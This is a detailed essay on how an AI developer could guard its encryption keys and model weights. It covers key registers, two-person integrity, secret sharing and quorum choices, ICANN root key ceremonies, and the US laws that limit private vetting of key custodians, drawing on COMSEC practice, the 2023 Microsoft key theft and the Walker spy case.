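The failure at Microsoft concerned the age of a key. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, using login tokens it had forged with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, reported in 2024 that the group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

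Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. According to the board, the company changed these keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after a change contributed to a major outage. The board also found that Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. A separate flaw made it possible to forge tokens for business and government accounts with a consumer key. The State Department detected the intrusion in its own mail logs and told Microsoft. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

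A register with an expiry date for each key would have raised an alarm in March 2021, two years before the intrusion. Retiring the key on time would have made the stolen copy useless, although the register would not have detected the theft. A developer faces the same temptation as Microsoft to postpone a key change, since a botched change can halt a training run and a delay seems harmless. The alert for an overdue key should therefore go to someone who does not run the network.

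The board also described a practice at Google that comes close to COMSEC accounting. Google gives many of its login credentials a unique identifier and records each one in a database when issuing it. A forged credential with a valid signature can still fail because the database has no entry for it.

### Who keeps the second record

The central office of record works because it learns of a key from the producer, independently of the custodian. A developer that generates keys in its own HSMs has no outside producer. Its link keys most resemble the government's code 7 keys, which are electronic keys that the account itself generates and tracks. The central office keeps no running record of those keys either, which the government accepts partly because its auditors still visit the account. A developer that copied the code 7 rules without the audits would have only the custodian's records.

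Internal audit is the easiest substitute. Its staff can work inside the closed network, read every log entry and compare the records after each key change. They should report to the board's audit committee, because a reviewer under the chief security officer would be checking their own superior. Even then, the same executives can influence the careers of both auditors and custodians. Internal auditors are well placed to catch mistakes or a lone thief, but would struggle to resist a chief executive who wants to skip key changes for six months.

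An outside audit firm is more independent, though the developer chooses it and pays its fees. A conventional yearly audit would also add little, because the auditor would typically test a sample of records produced by the company's own staff and report that the controls worked. To resemble the central office, the firm has to hold its own copy of the log and be free to count keys without notice.

Two industries have gone further, with schemes in which outsiders write the rules. Banks and payment processors follow PCI PIN, a standard for the keys that protect customers' PINs sent from cash machines and shop terminals. It requires detailed records of those keys, and Visa has the companies in its programme assessed every two years. Certificate authorities are audited yearly, many under WebTrust, whose criteria cover a signing key from creation to destruction. When an authority creates a new root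 key, the industry's rules call for an auditor to witness the process or for a video of all of it.

Neither scheme keeps a running record of each key as the central office does, and passing an audit does not guarantee that keys are secure. DigiNotar had passed audits against a comparable European standard before browser makers stopped trusting it. The schemes' main strength is that somebody outside the company can punish a failure. A card network can fine or exclude a processor, and a browser maker can stop trusting a certificate authority. No outsider has that power over an AI developer's private lines. An insurer or a large customer might gain it by contract, but would need to care about a network it never uses.

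The certificate industry later built something closer to a central office. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, where anyone can look for any that should not exist. A developer could not publish its register, but it could run a private version with an audit firm. Because the network has no outside connection, the firm's representative would have to come on site for the monthly key change, copy the signed HSM and encryptor logs, and write down the latest digest. With six link keys, this would take perhaps a morning.

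The firm would then know of each new key on the day the HSM created it, without relying on the custodian to report it. But the developer would still be the firm's client and could dismiss it for being inconvenient. A quiet dismissal would be harder if the contract let only the audit committee end the arrangement and required the firm to tell the full board about any unexplained copy of a key.

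## Requiring two people for every sensitive step

A custodian could copy a key and put the original back without any register or audit revealing it, so the government never leaves a custodian alone with a key. A developer can adopt this rule more directly than most COMSEC rules, because it depends on locks, rosters and software rather than legal powers.

### A safe that its own custodian cannot open

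A U.S. Navy safe that holds Top Secret keys has two combinations, and nobody may know both, so the custodian can open it only with an alternate. While a key is out, each of them must keep the key and the other person in constant view. Nobody may change both combinations or test both after a change. A locksmith can prepare the lock, but someone entitled to know the combination must choose and enter it. If one person learns both combinations, the account's staff change them, count everything in the safe and report an incident.

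The U.S. Army also uses no-lone zones, which are rooms where at least two cleared people must be present and in sight of each other whenever anyone is inside. Losing two-person integrity, even briefly, is a reportable incident.

Navy custodians can guard a machine that holds a key by putting it in a steel cage with two locks, or by pointing a camera at it if someone watches the screen constantly. A keypad lock on the door does not count. Users need not apply the two-person rule to equipment that does not let anyone extract its keys, which would cover a well-designed encryptor or HSM. A developer facing a state adversary should be more cautious about this exemption, since the adversary may know of a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't.

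The Navy's rules have a weak point that a developer should not copy. So that someone can open the safe when both combination holders are away, the account keeps a written record of each combination, wrapped in foil and sealed in a tamper-evident envelope. The rules allow both envelopes to be kept in the same container behind a single lock. Anyone with access to that container could open both, and the broken seals might go unnoticed until the next monthly inspection. Keeping the envelopes in two safes with different holders would add almost no expense for a developer.

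The second person is also supposed to be able to spot a wrong step, but the Army lets commanders appoint alternates who serve only as the second person and have not finished their COMSEC training. These alternates have the right clearance, but someone who has never seen a normal key load may not notice an extra copy of the key being made.

### The Walker ring

John Walker, a US Navy radioman, held a top secret cryptographic clearance and, according to USNI News (2014), had passed the Personnel Reliability Program, a psychological screening meant to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. He still sold keys to the Soviet Union for most of two decades. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* dates the Soviet access to US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, while a declassified NSA history released by the National Archives gives 1968 as the year he started.

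Walker needed only a short time alone with the key cards. He had 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired, and he copied the cards before destroying them. The Soviets could then decrypt traffic they had already recorded, probably using a cipher machine that North Korea had captured with the USS *Pueblo*. Walker recruited another Navy man, Jerry Whitworth, who kept supplying keys after Walker retired in 1976. The Soviets paid Walker over a million dollars and Whitworth about $400,000. The FBI caught them only after Walker's former wife reported him in November 1984.

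The Navy already required two people at the destruction of secret documents, which should have made this harder. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported in 1985 that the Navy would now "strictly" enforce the rule. But a witness who arrived only for the shredding would have seen nothing wrong, because Walker could have made his copies earlier in the 72 hours. The current Navy manual closes that gap by requiring two people from the moment a Top Secret key arrives until the account destroys it or passes it on.

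Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* reprints the abstract of an army officer's thesis on the case. The officer blamed cursory background investigations and the large number of people with access to keys, and concluded that the system had no effective way to detect or stop a single insider. The NSA history records a 1988 decision to emphasise two-person control. This took a lot of staff time. A former Navy man commenting under a blog post by Schneier (2005) recalled "a scheduling nightmare" because crews split into two groups, one for each combination.

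### Presence, approval and split knowledge

At a software company, a two-person rule usually means that one engineer asks to run a command and another approves it. This control is useful, but it would not have stopped Walker, who could have copied the key before destroying it with approval. Three different controls have similar names, and each fails to prevent some kinds of misuse.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
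|---|---|---|
| Two people present | One person photographing a key, removing a disk or attaching a device to an HSM | Commands that someone sends from elsewhere |
| Two approvals in software | One administrator exporting a key or adding an encryptor, even remotely | Physical tampering, and changes by whoever runs the approval system |
| Split knowledge | One holder using or giving away the key, wherever he is | Theft at the moment when the holders combine their parts |

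Split knowledge is the only one of these measures that still works when a holder leaves the building, because someone who robs or blackmails him at home can get only his part of the secret.

Some operations need all three controls. To restore a root key from a backup, several people could bring their parts to a no-lone room, where the HSM would not start until enough of them had identified themselves. Replacing a link key each month needs fewer controls if the HSM can encrypt the new key only for the 12 encryptors on its list. Changing that list is the sensitive step and should take two approvals.

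### Splitting a key so that one part reveals nothing

Cutting a key into pieces makes it easier for some of the holders to guess the rest. If four people each have a quarter of a 256-bit key, any three of them know 192 bits and have only 64 left to guess, which is within reach of a state's computers. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method called secret sharing that avoids this leak.

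Small numbers are enough to show how it works. The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 107 becomes 10. Let the secret be 42. A computer picks a random number from 0 to 96, in this case 13, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 42 + 13x

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The computer gives the first holder f(1) = 55, the second f(2) = 68 and the third f(3) = 81, and then erases the line.

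Any two holders can recover the line, because two points determine it. Between the first and third holders, the value rises by 26 over two steps, so the slope is 13, and 55 − 13 = 42. The other two pairs also get 42.

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line has the value 55 at x = 1. A secret of 42 would fit with a slope of 13, and a secret of 7 with a slope of 48. A secret of 60 would fit with a slope of 92, because 60 + 92 = 152, which is 55 modulo 97. Each of the 97 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the computer was equally likely to pick any slope, so more computing power doesn't help the holder. In ordinary arithmetic with positive slopes, a share of 55 would rule out every secret above 55.

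To require three holders out of five, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and picks two random numbers instead of one. For a real 256-bit key, it replaces 97 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

One weakness of the method is that a holder can lie. If the first two holders meet and the second reports 70 instead of 68, the calculation gives a slope of 15 and a secret of 40. Everyone else concludes that the backup is damaged, while the liar can work out the real secret, 42, if he saw the first holder's 55. Each holder should therefore enter his share directly into a device without showing it to the others, and the device should compare the result with the key's fingerprint in the register.

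The other weakness is that the whole key exists in one place when the computer first splits it and again when the holders combine their shares. Anyone who controls that computer at either point gets the key without corrupting any of the holders.

An HSM quorum avoids this for everyday use. The key never leaves the HSM, and each holder has a smart card or similar credential instead of a piece of the key. When enough holders present their cards, the HSM carries out a command, such as signing one certificate. The holders still have to trust the HSM and its settings. An administrator who could lower the requirement from three cards to one could bypass the quorum, so changing the requirement should also take a quorum.

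A developer can sensibly use both methods, with an HSM quorum for signing and secret sharing for the master key that protects the backups. If fire destroys the HSMs, the holders can enter their shares into a new one, which rebuilds the key internally.

### Choosing the quorum for a root key

The right quorum depends on how often holders are unavailable and how likely an adversary is to corrupt them. Suppose a root key has five holders, each absent 10% of the time and compromised with probability 1%, all independently.

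| Holders required | Enough are available | An adversary controls enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | About 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | About 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

There are ten ways to choose three people from five, and the chance that any particular three are all compromised is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance of theft with 3 of 5 is therefore about ten in a million, or 1 in 100,000.

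For a developer's root key, 3 of 5 seems a reasonable balance, because it would take three people either to use the key without authorization or to block its use. With 4 of 5, two holders who lost their cards or refused to cooperate could lock the company out of its own root key. Two holders being ill would be less of a problem, since the developer uses the key only a few times a year and can reschedule.

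The 1% figure is an assumption, and a state that concentrates on five known people might do much better. If it can compromise each holder with probability 10%, 3 of 5 fails about once in 117 cases and 2 of 5 about once in 12. The ranking stays the same, but the margin of safety is no longer comfortable.

Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose all five holders put their cards into the same workstation, and an adversary has a 1% chance of taking it over and sending the HSM his own commands while the holders believe they are approving something else. The chance of failure is then at least 1%, a thousand times the figure in the table, and adding more holders would not lower that minimum.

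A shared manager has a similar effect. Suppose three of the five report to the same person, who has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and each would follow an improper order from him half the time. The chance that he is corrupt and all three obey is 0.01 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 800. That is slightly worse than a 2-of-5 rule with independent holders. The administrator who issues replacement cards can be even more dangerous, because he may be able to issue three to himself.

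Developers should choose cardholders from different reporting lines and prevent any one administrator from replacing more than one card. The HSM, or a separate device with its own screen, should show each cardholder the exact command before they approve it.

### Six approvers for three sites

Two-person approval also changes the staffing of the three-site network, which so far has two central custodians for each layer. If each layer needs two approvals, both of its custodians have to be available. If each is absent 10% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. Adding a third approver to each layer, with any two sufficient, raises availability to 97.2% and brings the central staff to six.

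If approvals stay within each layer, an adversary needs two corrupt people in the outer layer and two in the inner, or four in all. Letting outer and inner custodians approve each other's requests would save on staff, but it would undo the separation between the layers, because two corrupt people could then get the keys to both.

### What the SL5 draft requires and what developers say they do

Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation partly by the limits of private vetting, since a company that knows less about its staff has more reason not to trust any one of them to act alone. Their draft also requires at least one custodian at SenL-5, the highest tier of the private substitute for clearances, to take part in operations on model weights. It doesn't require this for operations on keys, but a developer should, because the keys to encrypted media can give access to the same weights.

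The draft lets a developer enforce dual authorisation either by splitting knowledge cryptographically or through an approval workflow. The two methods are not equivalent, for the reasons in the first table. A developer should use both for root keys and backups.

The rules for physical access are stricter. All of the protected network's hardware sits in Red Zones, rooms built to standards for intelligence facilities. Only people at SenL-5 may enter unescorted, and two authorised people "must be present at all times". Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one tier below, needs a continuous escort. If "at all times" means round-the-clock staffing, each site needs 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness. Three sites would need at least 25. The Army's no-lone rule applies only while someone is in the room, and a developer that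 reads the draft the same way could lock and alarm an empty room instead of staffing it.

Developers have published little about how they handle keys, though some describe two-party controls on weights. In 2024, OpenAI described multi-party approval for access to weight storage. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights, as part of its stronger security measures for more capable models. These controls may protect weights differently in practice. If two people approve a grant of access and the recipient then works alone for weeks, the control resembles issuing a key to a single user. Requiring two people to approve each copy or export is closer to two-person integrity.

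Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a typical AI developer's controls from public documents, mainly Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They assumed multi-party access controls but did not claim that every developer has them. They also found no public record of who is responsible for maintaining the access policy. This is a serious gap for two-party approval, because whoever writes the list of commands that need a second person can also remove commands from it.

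### Key holders without clearances

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) uses a quorum whose members need no clearance. DNS translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures lets a computer check that an address is genuine. The chain starts with one root key, which ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps in HSMs at two guarded facilities in the United States.

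IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate an HSM that holds a root key in current use. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, a 3-of-7 quorum is available 99.98% of the time and has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of theft. ICANN has accepted a somewhat higher risk of theft than 3 of 5 would give so that it can more easily assemble volunteers from around the world.

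Each officer keeps a key to a safe-deposit box inside the facility, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. The box contains the credentials that activate the HSM. ICANN's staff therefore can't use the root key without the officers, who must get into ICANN's building to reach the credentials. The officers also witness the ceremony and report to the wider internet community on whether the staff ran it properly.

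*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 US government consultation, would have given each of several operators a share of the root key itself. ICANN instead uses shares for recovery. A separate group of seven people holds parts of the master key that protects the backups, and five of them would have to come together to rebuild it. Requiring more people makes sense for a rare and dangerous operation, since a delay of several days would matter less.

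ICANN holds about four ceremonies a year, according to its *Inside the Room*. The ceremony in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026 was scheduled to take an afternoon. The team signed the key for the last quarter of the year and destroyed two old HSMs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script with notes of what happened, footage from three cameras, and the logs of the signing computer and the HSM. It also provides the computer's operating system with a fingerprint, so outsiders can check that they have the same software. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes a script just for maintaining a safe.

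Scripts make it possible to see mistakes, of which there are quite a few. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years without an exception to the script. Four officers attended, one more than the quorum. A developer should expect exceptions too, and be somewhat suspicious of a long run of records that show none.

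The root key is easier to guard in public than a developer's keys would be because it signs data that anyone may read. A thief could use it to forge addresses but not to decrypt anything. ICANN can name its officers and broadcast the ceremony with little risk. A developer that did the same would show spies whom to approach, so it would have to show the recordings to its auditors instead.

The outside holders, however, are worth copying. A developer could give two of the five cards for its root key to employees and three to outsiders, such as a board member and people from two separate firms. The employees could not reach a quorum without an outsider, and the outsiders would need the company to let them into the building. The SL5 draft allows this arrangement if a SenL-5 employee escorts the outsiders. It would be too slow for monthly link keys, but a root key needs only a few visits a year.

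### When two people are not available

Dual authorisation can do harm when safety depends on an immediate response, and the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce warns organisations to consider this. A developer can avoid much of this problem on encrypted lines by letting one person shut down a link or revoke a certificate at any hour, but requiring two people to restore the link or load a new key. The worst result of either action by one person is an interrupted training run. A saboteur could still cut a link alone, but he would not learn any keys by doing so.

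Even in an emergency, a Navy commanding officer can order a safe opened without its usual holders only if at least two people are present. The people responsible for the safe then count its contents immediately and change the combinations as soon as possible. A developer could keep emergency credentials in two sealed envelopes in different safes, alert the audit committee when anyone opens an envelope, and then replace every key the credentials could reach.

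Some emergencies are predictable enough to prepare for. ICANN planned to replace the root key in October 2026, only the second replacement in its history according to ICANN. The August ceremony had already produced signatures both for going forward and for returning to the old arrangement, so staff could have reversed a failed change without reassembling the officers. A developer could likewise have its quorum approve a fallback before replacing a root key.

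ICANN has also had to make exceptions to its rules. In February 2020 it postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe would not open. Two months later, when the pandemic stopped travel, Crypto Officers posted their safe-deposit keys to the staff and watched by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that they would not need to repeat the exception soon. Because the staff held the keys that day, the quorum no longer physically restrained them, though the outsiders and cameras could still have exposed misuse. A developer should decide in advance which safeguards it would give up in such a case, and for how long.

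### Approval by habit

A second approver who always says yes adds little besides delay. Carlucci and colleagues concluded that ordinary variations in daily work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards without any single control failing. Two custodians who work together for years come to trust each other, and refusing a colleague's routine request starts to feel rude.

The NIST guidance suggests rotating approvers, which makes collusion harder and brings in someone who may ask why a step is necessary. Custodians see fewer requests than the engineers who approve access to weights or code, so they have time to read each one. On the three-site network, one approval per layer for each monthly key change comes to 24 a year, with perhaps a few dozen more for certificates, backups and repairs. An AI agent that asked for permission hundreds of times a day would soon wear down approvers'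 attention, so a developer should bundle an agent's requests into a single change that a person can check.

A developer can also measure how carefully people review requests by planting false ones, such as a request to encrypt a link key for a nonexistent thirteenth encryptor. If an approver lets through half of all bad requests, four tests a year have about a 94% chance of catching him at least once. The tester needs the authority to create requests but not to complete them, and the HSM should reject the false request even if both people approve it.

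## Vetting custodians without government clearances

Two-person handling works only with people who would object to misuse. A private developer can't rely on government clearances to choose them, so it has to do its own vetting, under employment and privacy laws written mostly with ordinary jobs in mind.

Few people need vetting. The three-site network needs six central approvers and two people to load keys at each site, or 12 in all. If each stays about two years and the company rescreens them every 13 months, it will carry out about six first screenings and six rescreenings a year. At one screening a month, the company can vet its custodians much more thoroughly than it could vet its whole staff.

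### What a clearance consists of

Government vetting starts with the job. Under eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, each agency assigns each of its national security positions one of three levels, based on how much damage someone in that position could do. The level determines how thorough the background investigation is.

The candidate then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. English for Heritage Language Speakers' *Security Clearance Information*, a briefing for people preparing for federal jobs, lists sections on employment, education, references, military service and foreign connections. The form also covers debts, arrests and drug use. Knowingly answering falsely is a federal crime.

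Investigators compare the candidate's answers with court, credit and police records, search FBI and intelligence agency files, and interview the candidate and people who know them. Some posts also require a polygraph. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*, the polygraph requirement varies even among posts with access to sensitive compartmented information, the government's term for closely held intelligence.

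The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a government guide to personnel vetting, explains that investigators send a report to a trained adjudicator outside the investigation, who judges the candidate's behaviour as a whole and makes the decision. Adjudicators follow 13 published guidelines, known as SEAD-4, on matters such as foreign influence, finances and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Unpaid debts, for example, count less against a candidate if an illness caused them and the candidate is paying them off. If doubt remains, the government refuses the clearance.

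After that, most positions fall under continuous vetting, which routinely checks for new information such as an arrest. A private employer can reproduce only some of these steps.

| Part of a clearance | For a private employer | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| SF-86 questionnaire | Open with limits | Disability law restricts medical questions, and a lie is usually only a reason for dismissal |
| Court, credit and employment records | Open with limits | Notice and consent rules, and California's limits on old convictions and credit reports |
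| FBI and intelligence files | Closed | No law gives AI developers access |
| Interviews with the candidate and people who know him | Open with limits | An outside investigator brings federal and California disclosure rules into play |
| Published adjudicative guidelines | Open | Anyone may adopt the text, though discrimination law affects how an employer applies it |
| Polygraph | Closed for screening | Federal law bars it, with narrow exceptions |
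| Continuous vetting | Open with limits | Commercial services report new arrests and lawsuits but have no intelligence |

The biggest loss from vetting without clearances is access to intelligence files. Suppose a candidate truthfully reports that he does occasional consulting for a trading company in Dubai. The government may know that a foreign intelligence service runs the company, while the developer can look up the registration and find nothing wrong. This would hardly matter against an ordinary thief, but the SL5 draft assumes a state adversary, which can build a cover that survives a search of public records.

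Current law does not give AI developers access to FBI criminal record checks, but that could change. Congress already requires private companies that run nuclear power stations to send their employees' fingerprints to the FBI for such checks. Criminal records would still reveal little about a candidate's foreign contacts.

The developer can copy part of the government's process at almost no cost by having one person investigate a candidate and another decide, and making sure that neither needs the post filled. It can also let rejected candidates appeal, as the government does for contractors' employees, who can put their case to an administrative judge. An outside lawyer could hear the few appeals that 12 posts would produce.

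### Five laws that apply to private vetting

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie-detector test, and from using the results of a test that someone else gave. An employer may ask an employee to take a test while investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the property involved and the employer reasonably suspects that person. Even then, the employer cannot dismiss the employee on the result alone.

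Another exception covers applicants to firms that supply guards, armoured-car crews or alarm staff. It does not clearly extend to people who manage keys, so a developer may not be able to use it by hiring custodians through a security firm. California also has its own law against making a polygraph a condition of employment.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for a background report, whether or not the report deals with credit. The employer must tell the candidate about the report in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting the candidate because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of rights, so that the candidate can correct mistakes. A federal agency can withhold that copy when releasing it would compromise a national security investigation, but a private employer cannot, even if it is defending itself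 against the same foreign intelligence service.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation or way of life, which an employer would want to know about before appointing a custodian. The employer must describe the inquiry, get the candidate's written consent and offer them a copy of the report, even if it hires them. The Act also bars most convictions more than seven years old from the report.

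Suppose a San Francisco developer offers an engineer a job as a custodian, subject to vetting. On Monday, its outside investigator reports that the engineer's brother received an unexplained payment from a company abroad. If the engineer has asked for a copy of the report, the developer must send it within three business days, by Thursday. The report lets an honest engineer explain the payment, but if he is working for a foreign intelligence service, his handlers will learn which payment raised suspicion and hide the next one better.

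Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", and that ICRAA can therefore prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Khawam and Schnabel, writing for Just Security in July 2026, suggest that Congress override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave their other protections in place.

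The complaint is fair, but employers have more legal room than it suggests. The duty to share a report applies to reports from outside investigators, so a developer's own staff can interview a candidate and his references and write an assessment without having to share it. They must normally give him copies of any public records they collect. When an employer already suspects misconduct, ICRAA's disclosure rules do not apply, and the federal rules on credit reports and polygraphs are looser. The difficulty is therefore mainly in screening people whom nobody yet suspects, which is also what a clearance investigation does.

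The California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA) has applied to employees and job applicants since 2023. A company must tell them what it collects, why, and how long it will keep it, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. People can ask to see, correct or delete what the company holds, with exceptions that include some security uses. It is unclear how far those exceptions protect an assessment by a company's own investigators, so an in-house file may not stay secret.

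A company can easily show that its vetting questions are proportionate for a custodian who can expose a month of traffic, but it would be harder to justify asking receptionists the same questions.

Thiergart and colleagues require multi-factor authentication at the double doors of every Red Zone, and a developer might use fingerprints or iris scans as one factor. If the testing site were in Illinois, the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) would first require a written policy and each person's written release, though the developer could make the release a condition of employment. The developer would have to destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it ended, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that came sooner. Anyone whose data it mishandled could sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Using a card and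 a PIN instead would avoid these requirements, but a custodian can lend those to someone else, unlike a fingerprint.

### Whether custodians must be citizens

Federal rules require the manager of a COMSEC account to be a US citizen. A developer that copied this requirement into a job advertisement would probably break the law. 8 U.S.C. § 1324b forbids employers with more than three staff to reject protected workers because of their citizenship status. Protected workers include citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. An employer may insist on citizenship only where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

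The COMSEC rule is such a regulation, but it covers only government accounts. A company with a defence contract must therefore choose a citizen to manage its government keys, but it is not allowed to require citizenship of whoever manages the keys to its own training network.

Section 1324b's protected group does not include people on temporary work visas. A developer could turn down an engineer on an H-1B visa whom it has employed for five years, but would have to consider a refugee who arrived last year. The section covers hiring, firing and recruiting for a fee, so a rule about which existing employees may become custodians is less likely to violate it. But other federal law forbids discrimination by national origin in job assignments too.

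Employers have faced legal trouble for reading security rules too broadly when hiring. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them because it wrongly believed export law required this. The department dropped the case in 2025.

A Department of Defense directive on contractor clearances refers to a "limited access authorization" for immigrants who need classified information in their jobs. The industrial security rules exclude COMSEC information from these authorizations, however, so a non-citizen cannot use one to serve as a key custodian.

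Citizenship is a crude test. John Walker was a citizen with a clearance when he sold Navy keys to the Soviet Union. The better argument for the citizenship rule is that investigators can check an American upbringing more easily, since the records of someone who grew up abroad may be held by the state that might have recruited him.

A lawful substitute would look at each candidate's ties. Khawam and Schnabel point to the US arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled technical data. Employers instead screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. A developer could ask all 12 people about these contacts, including those born in the United States, and record its reason for each refusal. These records would help it answer a claim that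 the test was a pretext for rejecting people of one national origin.

### The dispute over foreign researchers

Vetting custodians is a small part of a much larger debate about who should work at AI developers. Nevo lists personnel security among the five needs of a national programme to reach SL5. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields. Their priorities include vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important.

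An article on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, describes a hypothetical secure AI programme in which cleared data scientists and engineers act as gatekeepers. The site has a commercial interest in more jobs requiring clearances. According to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies how they guard against spies and insiders.

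A group of US senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, doubts that vetting can work at all for Chinese nationals at the national laboratories. They say that Chinese law requires citizens to support the country's intelligence work and that Beijing intimidates people abroad, so even an honest scientist may have no choice. This is a serious argument, because a background check looks for disloyalty or weakness, and a threat to someone's parents can coerce a person who has neither.

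In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a broad nationality restriction on Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, senators called for the government to take an active role in AI security but raised concerns about the order's process, transparency and strategic effect.

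Khawam and Schnabel argue against excluding foreigners. They cite a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States, as of July 2023, were born or educated abroad. China is recruiting from the same pool, so a rule that treated every foreigner as a risk would send some of the best researchers to China, the country it was meant to guard against.

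Under one proposal, employees with more sensitive access would face stricter vetting. Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Those who query unreleased models or test models for weapons-related abilities would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face an adapted version of the government's 13 clearance guidelines, a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

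Khawam and Schnabel's proposal still leaves some people out. Licence exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the arms export rules set a policy of refusing licences for them altogether. Khawam and Schnabel accept that developers may have to keep some employees away from weapons-related tests while letting them use the models for other purposes.

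The argument about talent is much weaker for key custodians, who must be careful and reliable but don't have to be among the world's best AI researchers. A developer can set a strict standard on foreign ties for 12 posts and lose almost nothing in recruitment, provided that it judges candidates individually. Individual judgment also suits the concern about threats to relatives, because naturalised and native-born citizens may also have close family abroad whom a hostile state can reach.

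### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Task Force replaces clearances with Sensitivity Levels, which run from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. The company assigns a level to every position and reviews it each year. Thiergart and colleagues set out the main duties in their draft standard and leave the exact definitions, vetting procedures and criteria for judging candidates to *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the Task Force issued in November 2025.

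| Level | Vetting | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | "Private SF-86", repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | "Private SF-86" | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | "Private SF-86" | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the candidate and references | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges two-person approval |
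| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also follows rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The "Private SF-86" is a disclosure packet modelled on the government form. The company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest level to close monitoring, at SenL-5, of everything the person does on the most restricted systems. The company screens people again when they move to a job at a higher level or when their behaviour triggers an alert. An alert can also lead the company to suspend the person's access immediately.

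All 12 people on the three-site network should hold SenL-5, including those who only load keys, because they work in Red Zones and would otherwise need an escort.

Two features of the scale look doubtful. Every employee fills in the "Private SF-86", even those with only ordinary corporate access. Collecting so much about them is hard to reconcile with California's proportionality rule, and it creates thousands of files that the company must protect. The rescreening intervals also barely differ between the top and bottom of the scale. Custodians are rescreened every 13 months, which is frequent compared with the five years or so between Top Secret reinvestigations before the government moved to continuous vetting. But each rescreening searches the same public sources as the last. If an adversary recruits a custodian the day after his screening, the next is 13 months away, and the company would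 change each link key about a dozen times before then.

Alerts between screenings would therefore add more for custodians than screening them more often. With the employee's consent, a commercial service can report a new arrest, lawsuit or bankruptcy within days. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover key custodians.

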